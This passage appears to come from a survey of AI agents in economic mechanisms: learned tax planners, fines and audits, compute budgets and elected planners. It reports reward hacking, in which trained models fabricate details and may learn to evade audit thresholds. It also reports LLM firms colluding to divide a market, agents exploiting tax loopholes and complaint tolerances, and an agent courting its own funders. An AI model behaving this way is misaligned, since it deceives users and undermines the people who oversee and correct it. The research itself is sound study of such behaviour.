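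The learned schedule had an odd shape, with its highest rates on average for incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest for the brackets just below and just above. Zheng and colleagues write that the economy is too complex for an intuitive explanation of such schedules. The lack of an explanation might be acceptable in a simulation, but it would be awkward for a planner that had to justify its rates to taxpayers.

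Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive", because the ranking of schedules depends on the chosen welfare function and on what the simulated agents can do. In the study's own baselines, for example, the Saez schedule always beat the US one on weighted utility, but with ten agents the US schedule often won on equality times productivity. The second measure counts coins but not effort, so a schedule can score well on it by getting agents to work harder than is good for them.

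The 2020 paper also tested tax schedules on people, who played the game for money on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. One of the learned schedules, with no further adjustment, achieved higher weighted welfare than the Saez schedule and about the same balance of equality and productivity. With AI agents, the planner had clearly beaten the Saez schedule on that balance.

### Shifting income between tax years

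High-earning agents in the AI Economist learned to avoid tax by concentrating their income in some years and earning little in others. If the rate is 50 percent on the first 100 coins each year and 10 percent above that, an agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total. If it instead earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next, it pays 50 on the first 100 and 10 on the second, saving 40 coins on the same income.

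| Schedule | Tax on 100 in each of two years | Tax on 200, then 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on the first 100, 10% above | 100 | 60 |
| 10% on the first 100, 50% above | 20 | 60 |
| 30% on everything | 60 | 60 |

Agents can lower their tax by concentrating income in some years only where marginal rates fall as income rises. Zheng and colleagues did not see this behavior under the US schedule, whose rates rise with income. The learned schedule had high rates in its middle brackets and low rates above them, so agents could gain by earning past the middle brackets in a good year. It still produced higher welfare than the alternatives because the planner had learned its rates against agents that were already doing this. A planner that used a single-year formula would not have accounted for it.

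Rising rates have the opposite weakness, because they reward an agent for splitting its income. Under the schedule in the middle row of the table, an agent that earns 200 in one year pays 60 if it uses one account, but only 20 in total if it splits the income equally between two. Tax authorities limit this among people by checking their identities, which is harder when an operator can open a new account for every copy of an agent. A flat rate removes the gain from both timing and splitting, but then the planner can redistribute only through the equal payment that everyone receives. Taxing average income over several years would also remove the gain from timing, but not from splitting.

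According to Rawat, tax avoidance also emerged when Mi and colleagues extended the approach in 2024 to 10,000 households in an economy calibrated to US data.

### The LLM Economist

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models for both roles, with one as the planner and 100 others as workers. All are copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers respond. The planner's best schedule is the one that gives the highest welfare after the workers have adjusted to it.

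At the start of a run, each worker receives a character and an hourly earning power, which is drawn from a distribution that the researchers fitted to US census data. One character is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. Another is a 45-year-old teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. At the start of each tax year, the planner reads a summary of incomes and utilities, the recent welfare figures and the best schedule so far. It can move each of seven tax rates by up to 20 points in either direction. In each of the year's 128 steps, every worker chooses its weekly hours, from 0 to 100, and sees its income, tax and utility. The simulator shares out the revenue equally and calculates welfare. A standard run lasts 3,000 steps, so the planner can adjust the rates about 23 times.

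The models don't change during the run. Karten and colleagues rely on in-context learning, in which the simulator writes past results into the next prompt and the model uses them to choose its next action. The prompts also include some of the reasoning. One example includes the conclusion that cutting the worker's hours lowered its utility, so it needs to work more than ten hours. With this help, workers can approach the best number of hours without working out any trade-off themselves.

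Karten and colleagues tested how much the set-up matters. They measured results as a share of the welfare in the best equilibrium:

| Steps in a tax year | Share of best welfare |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

Workers took about 120 steps to adjust to a change in tax rates. If the tax year is shorter than that, the planner judges a schedule before workers have finished responding to it, so it learns from misleading figures. Real governments face the same difficulty, since people may take years to change jobs or retrain.

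The wording of the planner's prompt had a similarly large effect. The planner reached 84.9 percent of the best welfare when one sentence encouraged it to try new rates and another told it to settle on the best ones. It reached 77.9 percent without the first sentence and 63.0 percent without the second. The choice of model also mattered. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o reached about 98 percent, while Llama reached 90 percent. A poor result may therefore be due to a weak model or a missing sentence in the prompt rather than a limit on what taxes can do.

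A planner of this kind can learn about a schedule only by imposing it on the population for a whole tax year. In *Economic World Model* (2026), a language model instead proposes several policies, runs each through a simulator of the economy and then picks one. Over five paired runs, this raised the welfare score by 6.1 percent compared with choosing a policy without the simulator, and by 6.6 percent when an epidemic hit the economy. The planner with the simulator generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes, and total hours of work rose. This approach depends on the simulator correctly predicting how people respond to tax, and the Saez formula depends on the same response.

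### The comparison with Saez

In the main test, Karten and colleagues let the planner set rates for the seven US federal brackets. Its rates raised welfare by 93 percent over the actual 2024 US rates, while a schedule they label "Saez" raised it by 114 percent. The Saez schedule also produced higher welfare than the planner in a second test, with three brackets and workers who followed a standard utility formula. Both results contradict the paper's abstract, in which Karten and colleagues write that their planner improves welfare "relative to Saez solutions".

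The two statements may refer to different benchmarks. The paper lists a baseline that applies the formula once, at the start of the run. The planner may have beaten that version, but the reported results are for a different one. Samuel Kleiner, a co-author of the paper, also reports in a thesis that the language-model approach achieved higher welfare than a policy calculated from Saez's formulas. The thesis checks the method against an exact equilibrium for two workers and one planner. This is a useful test of whether the simulation works, but the economy is very small.

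Karten and colleagues made the "Saez" schedule that won the seven-bracket test by varying the rates in the planner's final schedule along a grid and keeping the variant with the highest welfare. They did not use the Saez formula because they could not estimate a single elasticity for these workers. Their search could hardly do worse than the planner, since it started from the planner's schedule and kept only improvements, so we can learn little about Saez's theory from its win. The result does show that the planner missed an improvement of about 10 percent close to its own solution.

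The comparison also can't show how close the planner came to the best possible schedule, because a local search may miss a much better schedule that looks quite different. In the three-bracket test, the researchers estimated elasticities and solved for the rates, but they again started from the planner's solution. Running the same grid search from the US rates, with the same number of simulated tax years, would better show what the language model contributes. If the search did as well from there, the planner would have added little.

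Much of the 93 percent gain in the seven-bracket test may have come from tax rates that the characters approved of, rather than from better incentives or more redistribution. The test also used each worker's model to determine whether its character was satisfied with the taxes, and dissatisfied workers lost utility. The researchers set this penalty so that a mismatch of one bracket would halve a worker's utility, which means that removing the penalty would double it. For one worker whose progress the paper traces, the final schedule removed nearly the whole penalty.

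Utility also has no natural zero, so the ranking of the schedules is more informative than the percentage gains. A rise from 10 to 19.3 points is a gain of 93 percent, but if the scale started 90 points lower, the same rise would be from 100 to 109.3, a gain of 9 percent.

### Welfare weights that workers can change

Both projects gave extra weight to low earners by dividing by income. The LLM Economist divides each worker's utility by that worker's pre-tax income, and the planner tries to raise the sum. But workers' choice of hours determines their income, so it also changes their weight.

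Suppose a worker has a utility of 60 and an income of 30, which adds 60/30 = 2 to social welfare. A tax rise leads the worker to work less, and utility falls to 50 while income falls to 20. The worker now adds 50/20 = 2.5. If the other workers are unaffected, measured welfare has risen even though this worker is worse off and nobody has gained. A planner that looks only at the total has a reason to prefer this outcome.

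Karten and colleagues' derivation of the Saez formula has no term for changes in the weights, so under their measure, a planner that learns by trial and error could beat the formula simply by discouraging work. The AI Economist scaled its weights to always sum to one, which changes the problem but doesn't remove it, because an agent that earns less still gains weight relative to the others. It would be safer to base the weights on something the workers can't choose. Researchers can do this easily in a simulation because they assign each worker's earning power and can use it to score the result, even if the planner never sees it.

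### How strongly do language models respond to tax?

DeBacker and Ghenis (2026), in *What can LLMs tell us about the ETI?*, measured the elasticity of taxable income in language models directly. They asked each model to play a taxpayer with a given job and income, and told it its marginal tax rate would rise or fall by five percentage points. The model chose one of five answers about next year's income, ranging from a fall of at least 10 percent to a rise of at least 10 percent. The average elasticity was 0.364 for GPT-4o and 1.280 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with the 0.25 to 0.40 they cite from studies of people.

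These figures can go straight into the Saez formula. With *G* at 0.2 and *a* at 2 as before, the top rates would be:

| Source of the elasticity | *e* | Best top rate |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of people, low estimate | 0.25 | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 0.364 | 52% |
| Studies of people, high estimate | 0.40 | 50% |
| AI Economist, regression | 0.87 | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.280 | 24% |
| AI Economist, value that worked best | 3 | 12% |

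A planner that replaced its GPT-4o workers with GPT-4o-mini workers would therefore cut the top rate by more than half, even if its aims and the economy stayed the same. DeBacker and Ghenis did not test Llama-3.1-8B, which the LLM Economist uses for its workers.

GPT-4o's average elasticity is similar to human estimates, but it combines very different answers. In 80.5 percent of cases GPT-4o's answer implied no real change in income, compared with 3.1 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The remaining answers imply large responses to the tax. For example, if the rate rises from 22 to 27 percent, the share that a worker keeps falls by 6.4 percent. DeBacker and Ghenis count the answer "somewhat lower" as a 6 percent fall in income, which gives an elasticity of 0.94. The average therefore depends heavily on how they converted the multiple-choice answers into numbers.

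### When an AI agent chooses the hours

AI agents can also make or guide decisions for real taxpayers rather than simulate them. An assistant might recommend how many hours to work, or a delivery platform's agent might decide which shifts to offer. Zhang and colleagues show that this undermines a step in the Saez formula. The formula leaves out the harm to workers from a small cut in hours because it assumes they have already chosen the hours that suit them. If an agent chose the wrong hours, a small cut may make the worker noticeably better or worse off.

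They add a term for this error. Write *χ* for the net benefit to the worker of earning one more dollar, after tax and effort and in the planner's units. It is zero if the agent chose well, negative if the agent has the worker doing too much, and positive if too little. Rearranged to match the notation above, their condition becomes:

*T′* = (1 − *G* − *aeχ*) / (1 − *G* + *ae*)

With *G* at 0.2, *a* at 2 and *e* at 0.5, the best rate is 44 percent when *χ* is zero. It rises to 50 percent when *χ* is −0.1, because the tax then also reduces overwork, and falls to 39 percent when *χ* is +0.1.

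The tax authority can't work out *χ* from tax records. Zhang and colleagues prove that two economies can have the same incomes, elasticity and underlying preferences while a tax change helps workers in one and hurts them in the other. The difference lies in how the agents turn preferences into hours of work, which better tax statistics alone won't reveal.

To see whether real models make such errors, the researchers ran 4,500 trials on five models. Each trial listed 27 options for weekly hours and showed a score for each, which combined income, fatigue and unmet needs. When told to act as the user's assistant and maximise the score, the models picked the best option every time. In 720 trials per model, the researchers kept the scores on display but added a second aim, to favour completed work for a platform.

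| Model | Chose more hours than was best | Chose fewer | Average change per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9 | 0 | +0.03 hours |
| DeepSeek | 21 | 15 | −0.07 hours |
| GLM | 20 | 65 | −0.70 hours |
| GPT-mini | 196 | 11 | +1.54 hours |
| Qwen | 132 | 92 | +0.15 hours |

Qwen's recommendations look close to the best option on average, but they departed from it in almost a third of the trials, in both directions. For GPT-mini and Qwen, the extra hours fell mostly on the lowest-paid workers. No single correction to the tax rate would suit all five models, or even all the users of one model. The trials show that the errors can differ between models, but they don't measure how large the errors would be in a labour market, because the models were only answering prompts and nobody worked the recommended hours.

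A smaller test is also relevant to the simulated workers. When Zhang and colleagues showed the models the scores, they identified the best option in all 89 valid answers. When given only the formula for the score, the models found it in 26 of 90, and Claude accounted for 18 of those. With neither scores nor formula, they succeeded in 3 of 89. Most of these models could follow an incentive once it had been calculated for them, but often failed to calculate it themselves. A tax schedule that relies on precise optimisation may therefore work in a simulator that reports utility after every step, but fail with agents that have to work out the consequences of a tax themselves.

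Zhang and colleagues point out that correcting the agent's objective, letting users override it, or limiting what the platform may do would address bad choices by agents more directly than a tax, and they don't recommend tax as the main remedy. They also propose that providers disclose what their agents aim for and that auditors can inspect records of individual decisions. With that information, a government could at least put bounds on *χ* and tell whether a given tax rise would help.

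## Can fees, fines and budgets change what working agents do?

The taxpayers in those simulations stood in for people, and the tax mainly moved money between them. When agents do real work for an operator, a planner usually charges them to stop them from harming others, as with the $16 charge for a heavy job on the shared cluster. Economists call this a corrective or Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who made the case for it in 1920. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) summarises the reasoning. Market prices leave out costs that fall on third parties, so people do too much of whatever causes those costs. A tax equal to the harm from one more unit of the activity makes whoever causes the harm take it into account.

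### What to charge for

On the cluster, every heavy job did the same known amount of harm. Planners rarely have it so easy, and they often have to charge for something measurable that tends to go with the harm. Faivre and Cen write about taxes on AI companies, but their tests for a good tax base also apply to agents. Records must be able to confirm the quantity, it should track the harm closely, and the payer must be able to reduce it. Each obvious candidate has a loophole:

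| Charge per | Where the figure comes from | How an agent could pay less but do the same harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of compute | Cloud or chip meter | Use a smaller model for the same action |
| Message | Platform log | Pack ten requests into one message |
| Transaction | Payment records | Combine trades, or settle them elsewhere |
| Dollar of damage | Investigation afterwards | Hide the damage or its source |

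Suppose one agent uses $1 of compute to summarise reports, and another uses $1 to flood a small website with requests, costing the site's owner $50. A 10 percent tax on compute charges each agent 10 cents, which is too much for the first and far too little for the second.

Taxes on AI companies raise the same difficulty. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists data-centre electricity, carbon emissions and the number of computing operations as possible tax bases. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on electricity use rewards companies for using less, while a tax on reserved capacity rewards them for steadier demand. A planner can avoid this problem by charging for the damage itself, but it then has to find out who caused the damage, which makes the charge a fine.

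### How large a fine has to be

Suppose an agent can gain $10 for its operator by breaking a rule, and the planner catches one violation in five. A fine of *S* then costs the operator 0.2 × *S* on average, so it must be at least $50 to cancel the gain. *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gives this condition as *pS* ≥ Δ*π*, where *p* is the chance of a sanction, *S* is its cost and Δ*π* is the extra profit from breaking the rule.

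The planner also has to be able to collect the fine. If the operator has left a deposit of $30 and can abandon its account, the most it can lose is $30. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, its expected loss is $6, so breaking the rule for a $10 gain still earns it $4 on average. The planner could eliminate that average gain by raising the deposit to $50 or by catching one violation in three.

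False alarms raise the minimum fine further. If the planner also fines 5 percent of honest agents by mistake, breaking the rule raises the chance of a fine by only 15 percentage points. The fine must then be at least $67, and honest agents pay more than $3 each on average.

A planner can avoid penalising honest agents by tolerating a few complaints, but this also lets dishonest agents lie occasionally without penalty. Suppose buyers complain about 5 percent of honest sales and 30 percent of dishonest ones, and the planner acts only when a merchant's complaint rate exceeds 6 percent. A merchant can then lie in 4 percent of its sales without penalty. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) analyses a reputation penalty of this kind for merchant agents. The harm that a perfectly calculating liar could do almost quadrupled when the detection rate fell to 30 percent, and it rose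 more than fivefold when the rate of false complaints quadrupled to 20 percent. A real language model instructed to exploit the tolerance did less well than this ideal liar. It lied 47 to 77 percent of the time, and its reputation collapsed.

### Who or what responds to a fine

The deterrence condition assumes somebody weighs the fine against the gain. The agent might do this when it reads the rule, its developer might build the penalty into its training, or its operator might respond to the bill.

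*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested whether agents respond directly to fines. Twelve language models each chose a supplier of printer toner for a company, and the prompt included a state regulation requiring certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so obeying cost an extra $2,400. In one condition, the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Because the fine equaled the saving, breaking the rule would have cost no more than obeying it even if an audit were guaranteed. This addition lowered compliance in seven of the models and left five at 100 percent. Another condition combined a likely audit and a $7,200 fine with a statement that using certified suppliers was not mandatory.

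| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, small fine | "Not mandatory", large fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 18% |

Okamoto and colleagues compare the effect of the small fine to a well-known study's finding that parents collected their children late more often after daycare centres introduced a fine. The parents seemed to treat the fine as the price of permission to be late. But some of the models weren't calculating costs well either, since they didn't always choose the certified supplier when the large fine made it clearly cheaper.

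In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models almost always followed the incentive from an audit when the prompt gave the expected payoff of every option, but did so much less often when they had to work out the payoffs from the audit policy. Zhang and colleagues saw the same gap when models chose working hours. A planner that wants agents to respond to a fine may therefore have to show them the expected cost of each action.

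Penalties from other agents may not make agents contribute more to a shared pool. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had language models play a four-player public goods game in which players could punish one another. The option to punish raised final-round contributions by about twelve tokens in the human version of the game, but lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens among language models of every size tested.

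Developers can also put fines into training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning against a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. One reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, whether or not it was true. Models trained against it made up details about non-existent laws, novels and companies in 97 to 100 percent of tests. The researchers then checked a random share of answers with two larger reward models and fined any whose original score was inflated by more than a set tolerance.

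The economist Gary Becker's theory of deterrence implies that a fine of 100 with a 2 percent chance of an audit deters as well as a fine of 10 with a 20 percent chance. Wang and colleagues kept the expected fine constant and found that frequent, mild audits worked better. Raising the audit rate from 2 to 20 percent improved the models' win rate before an independent judge by about 4 percentage points, while rare, severe audits barely beat no audits. But the comparison is confounded because every audit also replaced the inflated score with a more accurate one, so frequent audits removed more of the reward for inflated answers even before any fine. When the researchers audited only suspicious answers, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, which may be a first sign of models learning to evade a predictable rule.

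A fine on the operator works through the people who have to pay it, so its effect doesn't depend on how the model reads or learns from penalties. Operators may pass the cost on to customers. Faivre and Cen note that this can still be corrective, since higher prices may lead customers to buy less of the harmful service. However, an operator may treat the fine as a business expense, and an agent can make many transactions before anyone sees it.

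### Fining agents that divide a market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested enforced fines in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, made the same two products, and each had lower production costs than its rival for one of them. In every round the firms chose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and prices fell as output rose. Economists call this Cournot competition. The agents couldn't communicate, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits and kept notes from round to round.

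The firms can earn more if each leaves one product to the other. The experiment replicates earlier work by Lin and colleagues, in which each product's price in dollars was 100 minus half the total number of units produced. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50. If each firm responds as well as it can to the other's output, the price settles at about $63 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes 60 units of its $40 product and none of the other, the price is $70 and each earns $1,800. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm about $356 more a round, at the expense of buyers.

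The researchers compared three regimes:

- **Ungoverned:** the agents' only instruction was to maximise long-run profit.
- **Constitutional:** the prompt also contained a written ban on collusion, on dividing the market and on cutting output to raise prices. It mentioned possible monitoring, but nobody enforced the ban.
- **Institutional:** software checked the market data for signs of collusion, such as a firm concentrating on one product. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and finally 100 percent of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. Persistent offenders faced suspension for several rounds, and firms that diversified again could earn relief.

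With the profits above, a 35 percent fine is $630 and deters only if the chance of a sanction is at least 56 percent. If the fine is 100 percent, or $1,800, a chance of about 20 percent is enough.

Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including pairs of the same model. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The score depended on how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than they would under competition.

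| | Ungoverned | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforced sanctions lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect. With the ban, the score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. The threat of sanctions was rarely enough alone, since 81 of the 90 governed runs had at least one sanction. The totals were 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

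The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the fines. In every round, the governed firms also saw a notice with their current status and advice to diversify across products. The researchers didn't test these notices without the fines, so some agents may have been following the advice rather than responding to the fines.

The software also triggered sanctions based on specialisation and concentration, the same two features the researchers used to score collusion. Two firms could score better on both and still keep prices high, and the main results don't include the prices buyers paid. Profits fell under the sanctions, but partly because the fines came out of them. The setting also made enforcement easier, because there were only two firms, they had no private channel, and the software tracked every unit they produced. The researchers had tried several schedules of fines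 in this market before choosing one, although they collected the reported runs afterwards.

Agents do follow some written rules, even though the written ban failed. Ten of the twelve models that Okamoto and colleagues tested obeyed a plain command in every trial when the prompt mentioned no fine. The models could see from the supplier list exactly which choices complied. In the Cournot market, an agent had to judge for itself whether making more of its cheaper product was ordinary business or market division, and the text of the ban also encouraged it to maximise its own profit.

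### Controlling an agent through its compute budget

A planner can also limit what an agent is able to do, which works even if the agent doesn't care about money. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose letting the people whom an agent affects decide how much compute it gets. The agent stops when the budget runs out. Their design works in repeated periods:

1. Outside evaluators set a safety ceiling on the agent's compute, and the company that deploys the agent posts a bond.
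2. Verified people spend a special currency on letting the agent run or on stopping it. The agent itself holds none of this currency.
3. The support for each side is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If five people give 4 units each to let the agent run, their support is (5 × 2)² = 100. One opponent who gives 36 units has a support of only 36, although the five supporters gave just 20 between them.
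4. The agent may start if its support reaches a minimum and exceeds the opposition by a set margin. A smaller margin is enough for it to continue.
5. A larger margin releases more compute, but never more than the safety ceiling. A signed licence records the amount, and the chip enforces it.
6. If auditors later find that the agent did harm, the company loses its bond to the opponents who suffered the harm.

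Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that hardware can prove how much compute an agent used but not whether the result was harmful. The design relies on trusted auditors to judge harm, with a chance to appeal. It also caps the company's liability at the bond as long as the agent stays within its authorised limits, so the deterrence condition applies to the bond just as it does to an operator's deposit.

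The design suits agents that serve a definable community, do more when they have more compute, and cause only reversible harm. People must also have real disagreements about the agent, and auditors must be able to check its outcomes. Chandra and colleagues rate agents that allocate a city's electricity or run a shared scientific laboratory as strong fits. They rule out general consumer chatbots, which have no definable community; personal assistants, which serve only one person; trading agents that compete against others, which have no legitimate electorate; and weapons, which cause irreversible harm. A compute budget is a weak defence against an agent that can do great damage with a single action that takes little compute.

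Nobody has yet tested the mechanism on a real agent. Chandra and colleagues prove that broad support can outweigh concentrated wealth, but the proof assumes that participants know one another's preferences, settle on an efficient equilibrium and don't vote under false identities. They consider the most serious problem to be that the agent may influence the people who fund it. An agent that runs a city's grid could win votes for a larger budget by behaving well until residents trust it, or by persuading them directly. Paying out bonds on audited results rather than on opinion reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

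### Agents that bid for the chance to act

Budgets can also determine which agent does the work. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a system in which agents work on a shared task, such as a mathematics problem, and pay for each turn. The agents run on the same language model but have different prompts, so one might plan while another calculates or checks. The populations had 10 to 17 agents, according to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026).

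At each step, every agent decides whether it has something to contribute, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the last agent to act collects the reward for a correct answer. Suppose a planning agent wins the first turn with a bid of 2, a calculating agent wins the second with a bid of 5, and the correct answer earns 8. The planning agent pays 2 to the system and receives 5, while the calculating agent pays 5 and receives 8, so each gains 3. If the answer is wrong, the calculating agent loses 5. Agents also pay regular rent and leave the population when their money runs out. The system replaces them with altered copies of the richest agents or corrected versions of the bankrupt ones.

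Unlike bidders in an ordinary auction, these agents don't choose their bids. Each new agent gets a permanent bid slightly above its strongest rival's, so that it acts at least once. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language models set their own bids, but fixed bids worked better. The payments therefore change which agents remain in the population rather than how any agent behaves.

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), one training method taught agents to bid too low as competition grew. When a higher bid still lost, the agent earned nothing, which was less than its past average, so the training lowered the next bid when it should have raised it.

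On mathematics problems, Qi and colleagues report that the accuracy of a group based on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 15.9 to 57.0 percent, compared with 51.9 percent for a single agent without the group members' restrictions. But 57.0 percent was the best run. The average was 43.9 percent, below the single agent. The group did better on average in financial research, where the researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time:

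| System | Average score | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without copies of successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered scores by 4.5 points on average, while removing the corrected versions of failed agents lowered them by 26.5. Most of the benefit seems to come from replacing and rewriting agents, although the payments help determine which ones go bankrupt.

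All the agents in this economy work on the same task for the same operator, so the results provide little evidence about agents whose operators have conflicting interests. Qi and colleagues also show that bankruptcy doesn't reliably remove colluding agents. Payments between members of a cartel cancel out, so the cartel can survive, and even become a monopoly, as long as it doesn't lose money in its dealings with everyone else.

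## What happens when agents elect the planner that taxes them?

In the tax simulations, researchers gave each planner an aim and left it in charge until the run ended, so it was accountable to no one. If the taxed agents elected their planner instead, they could vote out one that did badly. New candidates might also try tax schedules that a single planner would never have considered, and agents, or the operators behind them, might accept a tax more readily if they had a say in it.

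Kleiner (2025), in *Simulating Tax Policy*, added elections to a simulated tax system to make it more realistic. Karten and colleagues go further in the LLM Economist, writing that turnover "stabilizes long-run outcomes" and softens the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that rules fitted to past behaviour stop working because people behave differently when policy changes. But even without elections, their planner adjusts its rates every tax year as workers respond. Elections change who sets the rates and whom that planner has to please.

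### How the LLM Economist holds elections

Karten and colleagues describe the election procedure in two ways. In one, workers vote at the end of each tax year on whether to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger generated by a language model. In the other, agents elect a new planner by majority every year, after each candidate publishes its reasoning and a concrete tax schedule. In the smaller of the two reported runs, the workers themselves served as planner.

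When agents vote between the current planner and a challenger, much of the power lies with whoever generates the challenger. When they elect a planner from three or more candidates, voters can gain by voting tactically, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies. A planner drawn from the workers also pays the taxes it sets, so it has a private interest that an outside planner lacks.

In one sample platform, the candidate reasons that founders will back lower rates in the middle brackets and that teachers won't oppose a small rise at the very top. It promises an 18 percent rate on incomes from $47,000 to $160,000, a payroll tax credit, and two extra points of tax above $1 million. The simulated planner can't deliver the credit, because it only sets tax rates and the software shares out the revenue equally.

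### Two election runs

In the first run, two of three workers repeatedly elected each other as planner. Their utilities stayed around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25 percent lower. Karten and colleagues call this a "tyranny of the masses" and stress that nobody hard-coded it. The researchers set the yearly vote and the majority rule, so only the alliance came from the models. It would be more useful to compare the third worker with the same worker under an unelected planner than with the other two, because workers in this simulation can differ in earning power, and a low earner might have come last under any tax schedule.

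In the second run, 100 workers voted in an economy with three tax brackets. The planner changed almost every tax year, and each new one reset the tax schedule. Welfare jumped when a planner found an exceptionally good schedule and drifted when a poor one prevailed. Karten and colleagues conclude that this kind of search can outperform a fixed optimal tax when workers have different preferences. That may be true, but workers vote for the schedule that benefits them, so a schedule that is good for total welfare can lose the next election, while a planner aiming at total welfare would have no such reason to abandon it.

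Two runs with one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, show that these outcomes can happen, but not how often. The runs also fit badly with the claim that voting stabilises outcomes, because the three-worker run was stable at one worker's expense and the 100-worker run was not stable. To support the claim, researchers would need to run the same workers many times under elected and unelected planners, then compare average welfare and how much it varies from year to year.

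### Voting in circles

Frequent turnover need not mean that voters are confused. Suppose three agents can choose among three tax schedules, which leave them with these amounts:

| Schedule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 7 |

Agents 1 and 3 prefer B to A, agents 2 and 3 prefer C to B, and agents 1 and 2 prefer A to C. Each schedule loses to another by two votes to one, so a group that starts with A can vote to switch to B, then to C, and then back to A.

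All three schedules divide a total of 12, so a planner who compares total payoffs has no reason to prefer any of them. Over a full cycle each agent averages 4. An even split would give each agent 4 every year, but it loses by two votes to one against each of A, B and C. Under majority rule, any division of a fixed total among three agents can be defeated, because the other two agents gain by taking any agent's positive share and dividing it between them.

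In theory, the excluded worker in the LLM Economist could have broken up the alliance by offering one of its members a better tax schedule, but the alliance held. In the 100-worker run, either a voting cycle or voters choosing almost at random could produce the yearly turnover. Researchers could tell the two apart by asking every worker to compare the past schedules two at a time and checking whether the majority preferences form a loop.

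### When the median voter prevents a cycle

The economist Duncan Black identified a common situation in which majority voting does settle on one option. The options must lie along a single line, such as a flat tax rate from 0 to 100 percent. Each voter must also have single-peaked preferences, meaning they have a favourite point on the line and like options less the further they lie from it on either side. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option.

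Suppose five agents favour flat rates of 10, 15, 30, 35 and 40 percent. In a majority vote, 30 percent beats any higher rate because the first three agents prefer it, and any lower rate because the last three do. The middle-report rule for capping heavy computing relied on the same kind of preferences.

The three schedules in the table can't meet this condition. If three options lie on a line, a voter with a single peak never ranks the middle one last. But agent 3 ranks A last, agent 2 ranks B last and agent 1 ranks C last, so no order works. Schedules with several independent rates generally have this problem, and the planners in the LLM Economist set three or seven. The characters' satisfaction with their taxes could violate the condition even with a single rate. A low earner's share of the revenue may grow as the rate rises, but its utility drops sharply when the rate passes the level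 its character will tolerate. Beyond that point the growing payment lifts its utility again, which gives it a second peak.

A designer can restore the theorem's conditions by letting agents vote on a single number, such as a flat rate with the revenue shared equally, but the planner then can't treat middle and high incomes differently. The winning rate may also be far from the rate that maximizes welfare, because majority voting doesn't measure how strongly voters feel. In the example, 30 percent beats 15 percent even if the three agents who prefer it barely care and the other two would gain a lot from the lower rate.

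### Electing a leader for a shared lake

Taxes divide money, so one agent's gain is often another's loss. Elections work more easily when agents share an interest. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tests such a case with a simulation called AgentElect.

In the standard version, eight agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tons. Each month, each agent privately decides how much to catch, and the remaining stock then multiplies by a random factor between one and three, up to the lake's capacity. With average growth and a full lake, each agent can take 6.25 tons a month without shrinking the stock. A run lasts six months but ends early if the lake is nearly empty.

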